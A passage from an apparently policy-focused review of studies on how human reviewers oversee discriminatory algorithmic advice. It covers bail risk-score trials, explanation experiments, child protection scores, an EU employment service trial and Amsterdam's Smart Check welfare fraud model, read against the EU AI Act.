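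Some gaps show up in flagged files, but each reviewer sees only a small sample. Suppose flags are wrong 40% of the time in one group and 50% in another. A reviewer who correctly judged ten flagged files from each group would still find at least as many wrong flags in the first group as in the second about 41% of the time.

A flag can also be both correct and discriminatory. Suppose Ana's claim did contain a mistake, but the model flagged it because she is not a citizen and passed an identical claim from a citizen. Her reviewer would find the mistake and conclude the system had worked. Experiments on discrimination therefore have to compare outcomes between groups as well as count the errors reviewers catch.

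### Professionals warned that an AI discriminates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. Each also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to return.

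The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals in human resources earned more if a person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned what a borrower had returned.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems, which the researchers had trained on the applicants' results. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most real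 reviewers would get.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the discriminatory system, they favoured men instead, and the system also made them less likely to choose Italians. Neither system changed how much participants' own stated preferences influenced their choices.

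The AI advice had little influence on participants, and about equally little whether or not the system was fair. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair system as from a fair one. Both public summaries fit the data, although they seem to disagree about how much participants relied on the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The advice was still enough to reverse the direction of gender bias, so an office should not assume that advice is harmless because its staff mostly ignore it.

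The payment scheme gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory advice, because most of them would have earned more by following either system than they did by making their own choices. Real employers can create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective. They expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Article 26 of the AI Act requires reviewers to have authority, but that authority may achieve little if they believe their employer prefers the biased result.

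The interviewees thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, and they doubted that it could grade an interview. They also wanted guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Feedback would help them find errors, but they would still need results broken down by group to find discrimination.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI that had racial preferences. Participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

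*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the AI's matches, and that more human deliberation led to fairer results. This supports giving people time to think. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because recruiters who search a database are making their own selection rather than looking for bias in a recommendation.

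### Explanations that highlight gender

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people correct an AI that follows stereotypes. They asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendation was wrong for six of the biographies. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

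One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" and "students". A third saw highlighted words related to gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies. The researchers picked biographies on which the models agreed, so everyone received the same recommendations.

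| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in professors wrongly called teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. The additional overrides were not significantly more accurate.

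Even so, showing participants the gendered words halved the gap in the table. Without explanations, participants wrongly called 41.3% of female professors teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. The gap narrowed because participants who saw these words became more willing to override the AI whenever it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mistook more male professors for teachers. Their decisions became more equal, but they did not get better at telling when the AI was right.

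These participants in effect applied a separate threshold for women by hand. An office that sets separate thresholds in software can choose the size of the adjustment and test it on later cases, but here the size depended on how suspicious each person felt. People who gave the AI the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. As suspicion grew among people who saw gendered words, correct and mistaken overrides rose at about the same rate.

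The result for job-related words is more worrying for public bodies, because most explanation screens would show inputs that look relevant. Highlighting these words made the AI seem fair. Participants then corrected fewer of its errors about men, and the gaps between women and men grew.

### Why a visible protected characteristic is a poor sign of unfairness

Participants in this experiment saw highlights of the words each model used, and they mistook gendered words for evidence of biased results. Both models gave identical advice on these biographies, so neither was more unfair to the women in them.

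A model's use of a protected characteristic can also benefit a group. For example, a version of COMPAS that considered sex could have benefited women. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people dropped their objections to sensitive inputs after learning that these inputs made a model more accurate or equalised its error rates.

Conversely, a model can discriminate even when its explanation shows no protected characteristic, either because it uses a proxy or because a developer has disguised the discrimination. A reviewer could easily mistake a proxy such as time since registration for a neutral administrative fact.

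Visible use of a protected characteristic can still matter legally, since treating people differently because of their sex or origin may be unlawful regardless of the error rates. A lawyer can settle that question once for the whole system, so it makes little sense to leave it to each reviewer, who would have to guess from one file whether a highlighted word had done any harm.

### Risk scores and racial disparity

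A score that treats groups fairly by one measure can still lead to unequal decisions if people use it differently for each group. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested this with 554 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 25 real defendants was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. All participants saw the defendants' race, age and criminal record, and some also saw a score from a model that did not use race and was well calibrated.

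The researchers measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant:

influence = (average prediction with the score − average prediction without it) / (score − average prediction without it)

An influence of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9%. For example, if people estimated a risk of 30% and the score was 40%, they would raise their estimate to about 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

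Higher scores raised participants' predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small absolute difference that was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%).

Race itself did not significantly predict these departures from the score once the researchers accounted for other facts. But Black defendants had longer records on average, and participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. The same double-counting could happen in a benefits office. If an explanation lists "registered recently" as a reason for Ana's score, her reviewer might treat it as an additional ground for suspicion.

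The score made people's predictions more accurate. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, with a similar share of the possible improvement for Black and white defendants. But even with the score, the rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. The model alone had a lower overall rate, 10.1%.

Green and Chen also asked participants how fair the score was. Participants' answers had no significant relationship to the racial gap in the score's false positive rates among the defendants they had seen. They had little evidence to judge by, since with 25 defendants a single case can change one group's rate by several percentage points.

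### Explanations of risk scores before trial

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, repeated this kind of experiment with explanations. Their 559 participants each rated 30 defendants from ProPublica's Florida data from 0 to 10. One group worked alone and another saw only the model's score. Two groups also saw feature attributions. One of them saw a full list of what raised or lowered the score, and the other saw only the strongest factor in each direction. Two more groups saw three counterfactuals, which were changes, such as a younger age or fewer past convictions, that would have put the defendant in a different risk category. The counterfactuals could change any input for one of these groups, but only three inputs considered especially important for the other.

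Compared with the score alone, no explanation significantly improved the accuracy of participants' predictions or significantly reduced the racial gap in their false positives. In every group that saw a score, participants relied on the model more when it was more accurate on the cases they had seen, but no group adjusted its reliance in response to the model's racial gap in false positives.

There were two partial successes. People who saw the full list of factors gave fairness ratings that matched the model's measured racial gap, but they did not adjust their reliance on the model accordingly. The match may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many such tests. People who saw the more varied counterfactuals made better predictions about defendants for whom the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve, however, so they may simply have departed from the model's score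 more often, including when it was right.

In contrast to Green and Chen's result, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap between the reductions was 0.15 points when participants saw only the score and 0.59 points with the varied counterfactuals. One participant assumed the algorithm would be racist and lowered its scores for Black defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that publicity about biased algorithms may explain the change since the earlier experiment.

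This resembles the response to gendered words. People who expect a bias may correct for it without knowing how large it is or whether it affects the case in front of them. Their correction can reduce inequality when the expectation is right, but it would create a new inequality if the developer had already fixed the model.

### Displays of a model's measured bias

An office could instead show reviewers the bias that an auditor has measured. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 American lay participants, who decided whether to grant parole. A chart showed them how much the AI's precision supposedly differed between Black and white people, which group this harmed, and how much each input contributed.

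Every participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both the recommendations and the chart. The researchers built the profiles so that each criminal history appeared equally often across races and sexes. For each participant, they calculated the absolute gap in accuracy between groups. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased participant who was right 60% of the time.

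| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced both racial and sex bias compared with people deciding alone. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy gaps between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody becomes fairer. With eight decisions, a participant judged only four people of each race, so one decision changed the accuracy for that race by 25 points. The researchers report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant problem from the unequal numbers of decisions, but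 the measured accuracy gaps closely follow the chance values. The gap by sex also fell about as much as the gap by race, although the charts showed only racial bias.

The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of oversight, because the recommendations contained no discrimination to catch. The researchers designed them to be right half the time for every group. They also generated the bias shown in the charts at random and paired high-bias and low-bias charts equally with right and wrong advice, so the charts could not help anyone decide which recommendations to reject.

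The charts also did not clearly make people more sceptical. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time. Most participants understood the charts, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. However, they rated the system as harder to use with the charts.

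The idea still deserves a fair test, with a model that really discriminates, charts of its measured bias, and the same number of decisions in each condition. But even an accurate chart may leave a reviewer unsure how to act. A reviewer who sees that the model's refusals are less reliable for Black prisoners knows to be more sceptical of them, but not which ones are wrong. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) found a similar problem when people received feedback on their own bias. Feedback alone did not lead them to change their criteria because they did not know how to change their decisions, so they also needed guidance on which criteria to use.

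### Accurate but irrelevant information

Suppliers can make discrimination harder to notice with explanations that contain nothing false. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes a model the researchers built that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate on their data because almost all candidates passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

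The researchers asked 83 online participants to review eight candidates and judge whether each would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the university where computer scientists had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw these statistics, plus charts comparing the candidate's details with other people's and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

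People who saw the most material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other participants. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least and were more satisfied with its explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that saw the least rated the model's racial fairness 3.9 on average, while the other two groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups.

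In the group given the least material, 12 of 28 people noted a problem with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule, although it was as simple and extreme as a discriminatory rule can be. Discrimination would be much harder to detect from eight cases if the model raised the predicted risk only slightly for one group.

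The profiles of similar candidates were especially misleading because they showed real exam results where a reader might have expected the model's predictions. Most Black men in the data had passed, so showing the model's predictions for them would have exposed the rule. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to report accuracy, but a reviewer could not have learned from the 93.7% accuracy figure that the model predicted Black men would fail.

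## Trials and records of real officials working with algorithmic advice

Besides running online experiments, researchers have studied judges, child protection workers and employment counsellors deciding real cases, through randomised trials or records of past decisions. Nearly all these studies test the effect of a score or recommendation, not of an explanation. The exception is an experiment at a European public employment service, in which some counsellors saw only a risk score and others also saw the main reasons for it.

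### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

A judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it (the selective labels problem). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a randomised trial can still measure how algorithmic advice changes the number of mistakes.

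Suppose a court shows its judge a risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 500 | 520 |
| Released, new arrest | 200 | 190 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 290 |

Because the court assigned the cases at random, about the same number of people in each group, N, would stay out of trouble if released. The judge demanded bail unnecessarily from N − 500 people in the first group and N − 520 in the second, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whatever N is. It also prevented 10 mistaken releases, so the judge made 30 fewer mistakes, though the total in each group is still unknown. The method assumes that the score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

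Researchers can also estimate how the score would have performed alone, although no court used it without a judge. They know what happened to everyone the judge released, including people for whom the score recommended bail. Because they don't know how the people from whom the judge demanded bail would have behaved without it, they make opposite assumptions about that behavior to calculate the score's best and worst possible results. If the judge did better than the score's best possible result, the judge outperformed the score regardless of the missing outcomes.

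### Bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, and four counties in Utah tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime separately, each from 1 to 6, and has a flag for violent crime. Local rules then turn these results into a recommendation on release.

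*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Wisconsin procedure. Court staff calculated the scores for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and relevant criminal history. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes supplied details about the defendant's job and family.

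The Utah trial, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Triage Score*, randomised defendants instead of cases. Judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, so defendants were very unlikely to learn whether the judge had seen the score.

Neither trial tested explanations. Every judge who received the simple model's scores also received the inputs behind them, so the trials show what happened when judges had both, but not whether seeing the inputs made a difference.

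The table compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, including recommendations the judges never saw. The Utah agreement figures are calculated from the published shares.

| | Wisconsin, not shown | Wisconsin, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
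| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. A court that knew only the 75.5% figure might conclude that its judge relied heavily on the tool, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway.

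The tool's recommendations pushed towards bail in Wisconsin, where they were harsher than the judge's decisions, and towards release in Utah, where they were much more lenient than the judges' decisions.

### Effects on judges' mistakes

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It also did not improve the judge's ability to tell which recommendations to override.

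The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed bail unnecessarily on more people. This pattern was especially strong for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and found that its decisions were also too harsh.

This comparison depends partly on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. For violent crime, the judge did better than the tool when an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63, and below it the result was unclear. No weighting the researchers tried clearly favoured the tool.

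The final results appear in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The tool changed some decisions more than one would expect from the overall agreement figures. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released without bail was 58% when the judge did not see the tool's output and 45% when the judge did. Most of this drop was matched by a rise in the share given bail of $500 or less.

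But the tool had no significant effect on missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. Defendants committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. The early analysis by Imai and colleagues had found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, widening an existing gap, but had found little effect on racial differences.

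Danser and colleagues offer two tentative reasons for the lack of improvement. The tool may have predicted poorly, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect, since the researchers estimated that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If either reason is correct, a better explanation of the score would not have helped much, because showing the judge why a score was high would not have made the prediction more accurate or bail more effective.

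### A score for the effect of the decision

The 2026 analysis of the Utah trial addresses the second problem. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge also needs to know what the defendant would do with bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by what they would do in each case.

| | With bail, no new arrest | With bail, new arrest |
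|---|---|---|
| If released without bail, no new arrest | Safe | Backlash |
| If released without bail, new arrest | Preventable | Hopeless |

Bail prevents a new arrest only in the "preventable" group. In the "backlash" group, it leads to an arrest that would not otherwise have happened. Even a perfect risk score, which would separate the top row from the bottom row, could not distinguish "preventable" cases from "hopeless" ones.

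Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would reduce the first person's chance to 10% and leave the second person's unchanged. They have the same risk score, but the case for bail is much stronger for the first. The proposed "triage score" would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each group. The court would then weigh the harm of new crimes, the cost of bail and the regret of imposing it unnecessarily.

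Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so the method needs strong assumptions, in particular that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the files the judges used, including the police accounts.

The existing tool's effect on decisions in Utah could look good or bad depending on the weights the researchers chose. Judges who saw the tool were more lenient, so it generally looked better when the researchers gave more weight to avoiding bail. Imai and colleagues developed a way to evaluate decisions but did not build a triage score for courts to use.

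This distinction also matters for explanations. A feature attribution might correctly show that two missed court dates raised a defendant's score without giving the judge any evidence that bail would prevent a third. Similarly, a benefits office would be wrong to treat the reasons for a flag as reasons to stop a payment.

### Whether overrides help

The Dane County judge did better than the tool, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they used. These judges all received recommendations and often overrode them, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The study did not test explanations.

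The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they compared the released defendants' rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Because cases reached stricter and more lenient judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

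On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

This does not necessarily contradict the Wisconsin result. In Wisconsin, the tool did worse mainly because it recommended bail too often. Angelova and colleagues remove that difference by fixing the release rate. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge but still make worse decisions because its threshold is too strict. The two studies also covered different tools and courts.

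The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded data. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

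Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the study covered just 62 judges, so these differences are only suggestive. Even so, judges with similar override rates differed widely in how well they decided.

### Racial gaps and the effect of a recommendation

Overrides can also widen racial gaps. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a risk tool that Virginia introduced in sentencing to identify low-risk people who might avoid prison. Judges' departures from its advice were associated with the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences relative to the advice, which may indicate bias in how judges used their discretion. In the researchers' simulation, always following the tool would have reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. This study also tested only the advice, not explanations of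 it.

A recommendation can influence judges even if it adds no information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge might follow advice despite serious doubts, and a clearer explanation of the score would not change that incentive.

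Studies that compare outcomes before and after a court adopts a score can wrongly credit the score with the effects of other reforms. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that more defendants were released after one set of reforms, with no evidence of more missed court dates or new charges. But most of the changes occurred before staff had completed the risk report, so the report could have had at most a small effect on judges.

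The 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, covering 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently.

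Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign of over-reliance, partly because the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. That conclusion seems too reassuring, because frequent overrides do not show that judges reject the right recommendations. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study overrode recommendations often and badly. They could have been rejecting too much good advice while still accepting some bad advice.

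### Child protection workers and faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that officials can notice a faulty score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate, with help from a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether a child will later enter foster care. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so workers unknowingly saw some incorrect scores.

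In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the scores the software should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers did this without an explanation of the score. They had other information about the family, which may have conflicted with a score based on faulty inputs. The result is encouraging for human review, but well-informed officials have a good chance of noticing this kind of error and are less likely to notice the errors of a model trained on biased labels.

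Cheng and colleagues later studied four years of decisions in the same county, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When workers made the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the algorithm's limitations.

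This is the opposite of the pattern in Virginia, where discretion was associated with harsher treatment of Black defendants. The effect of human review on racial gaps varies, so an office needs to measure what its own reviewers do. The workers could have narrowed the gap by declining unnecessary investigations of Black families, by overlooking children who needed help, or both, so a smaller gap does not prove that they chose the right families.

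In *Better Together?*, a field experiment outside Allegheny County, Grimon and Mills randomised whether child protection teams saw a risk score, then used hospital records to track injuries to children. The records covered children whether or not a team had investigated, which avoided much of the selective labels problem. Injuries treated in hospital were around 30% less common when teams had access to the score.

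The teams' discussion notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on other information in the reports. Following the score more closely does not fully explain the improvement. A score can therefore improve decisions without an explanation, and high agreement with the score is not necessarily the goal. But the trial does not show whether an explanation would have added to the benefit or distracted the teams from the other information.

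### Explanations at a public employment service

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested explanations directly at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. When people registered as unemployed, counsellors had to assess their risk of remaining involuntarily unemployed for at least a year.

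The researchers built a model that combined many decision trees. It gave each person a probability of long-term unemployment and a rating of low, medium or high risk. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and they recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. Unlike in the bail trials, they could observe this outcome whatever the official had decided.

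The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two groups of three. The 79 counsellors in one group saw explanations, while the 77 in the other saw only the probability and rating. The explanations used SHAP feature attributions. For a high-risk rating, counsellors saw the six facts that had raised the person's score most. For a low-risk rating, they saw the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three of each.

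### A conflict over college education

The researchers suspected that explanations would cause trouble when they contradicted counsellors' beliefs. To find such conflicts, they looked at the centres without explanations and identified which facts were associated with the model's high-risk ratings and which with counsellors raising or lowering a rating.

College education stood out because the model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower the ratings of people with a degree. The researchers then analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. For cases in the comparison centres, they worked out whether an explanation would have listed college education, so they could compare similar cases with and without the explanation.

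The figures below, calculated from the published estimates, show how the accuracy of counsellors' final assessments differed when they saw explanations. A negative number means the assessments were less accurate with explanations.

| | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk ratings | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Ratings that counsellors kept | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
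| Ratings that counsellors changed | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

Explanations were associated with slightly worse decisions even when they did not mention college education. When they did mention it, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points, a highly significant difference. Most of this further drop came from cases where counsellors changed the rating.

A hypothetical jobseeker is 58, has a degree and receives a social integration subsidy. In this model, being over 56 and receiving the subsidy were both associated with a high-risk rating. A counsellor who sees only the rating may think about the person's age, recent work and finances. If the screen also lists the degree as a reason for high risk, the counsellor may find this implausible and lower the rating, paying less attention to stronger reasons for concern.

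Wan and colleagues propose this shift of attention as the cause, but they did not measure it directly, for example by tracking what counsellors looked at or asking which facts they had considered. The counsellors might instead have lost trust in the model as a whole after seeing one reason they thought was wrong. The explanation was faithful, because the degree really had raised the score, but either process would make it harmful.

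When an explanation included college education and counsellors kept the high-risk rating, their confidence was about 0.17 points higher than in similar cases without an explanation, even though the ratings they kept were less likely to be right. Their confidence did not rise when they changed the rating.

### How much weight the result can bear

This experiment is more relevant to public bodies than an online task because professional counsellors used the system in their ordinary work for months. Its main weakness is that the researchers randomised only six job centres. Counsellors at the three centres with explanations might have been less accurate even without them, and the analysis did not adjust for which centre a counsellor worked at.

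That problem makes the 3.5-point overall difference hard to interpret. It is less serious for the additional 10.4-point drop, because a general difference between centres would affect cases whether or not the explanation mentioned college education. The drop could still be misleading if some centres were particularly bad at assessing graduates.

The explanation may have influenced which ratings counsellors kept and which they changed, so the cases in each row may not be comparable. The total for all high-risk ratings avoids this problem. The published analysis covers only this one conflict and only high-risk ratings, so it does not show the average effect of explanations across the whole service.

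The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed who struggled to find work. In another period, the counsellors' belief about graduates might have been more accurate than the model's predictions, and an explanation that exposed the disagreement could have helped them correct the model's error. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that an organisation cannot know beforehand whether such a disagreement will improve decisions or make them worse.

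Part of the difficulty is that a counsellor could check whether a person had a degree but not whether the degree made long unemployment more likely. This fits the laboratory finding that explanations help most when people can use them to verify the answer. The counsellors also received no feedback on whether their assessments were right, so they had little chance to learn when the model's surprising reasons deserved attention. Wan and colleagues recommend giving counsellors that feedback and explaining how the developers trained the model and why it might associate a degree with higher risk.

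### Consequences for explanation requirements

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act rest on the assumption that reviewers who can interpret an output will oversee it better. The bail, sentencing and child protection studies show that officials sometimes benefit from a score, sometimes ignore it, and sometimes override it badly, but they do not test this assumption. The employment service experiment tested a common form of explanation and found that faithful reasons could lead professionals to make worse decisions.

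Explanations for reviewers cannot be assumed harmless, though one experiment with six job centres is not enough to reject them in general. A public body that installs a feature attribution screen may meet a documentation requirement while making its staff less accurate.

The duty to give reasons to the affected person has a different basis, and an office can meet it without showing the same explanation to every official before they decide.

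The Wisconsin trial offers a practical model for testing the reviewer's screen. An office could show the score in every case but add the explanation only when the case number is even. Experienced staff could recheck a random sample from both groups without knowing whether the first reviewer had seen the explanation. In a benefits office, unlike a bail court, a thorough check can often establish whether the claim was correct. The office could learn within months whether its explanation helps reviewers clear people like Ana without leading them to dismiss correct flags.

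## Audits of welfare fraud models in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Amsterdam, Rotterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have each used a machine-learning model to select welfare claims for checking. None of the audits tested how explanations affected officials, but Amsterdam's case shows what happened when a city followed most of the usual advice on explainability and bias before its model went live.

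### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam spent hundreds of thousands of euros on its Smart Check model, hired consultants, spoke to academics and asked a council of welfare recipients for their views. The recipients sharply criticised the plan, but the city continued with it. The city's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI.

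Amsterdam's model was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model that adds up one curve per input. Its 15 inputs came from data on applicants' addresses, housing, earlier benefits, income and assets. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that none of the inputs stated a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic origin, though the developers knew that some could be proxies.

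Before Smart Check, staff read new applications and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city intended the model to take over that first screening. The model labelled an application "investigation-worthy" if its score exceeded 0.56. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

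The planned safeguards for human review were also thorough. One enforcement employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and someone from the income department would make the decision. The Municipality of Amsterdam planned training and written instructions to counter automation bias, and said the system made clear which data had led to a label.

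The weakest part was the training data, which came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively, so even an easily interpretable model could learn any prejudice in their judgments.

### One model under four fairness measures

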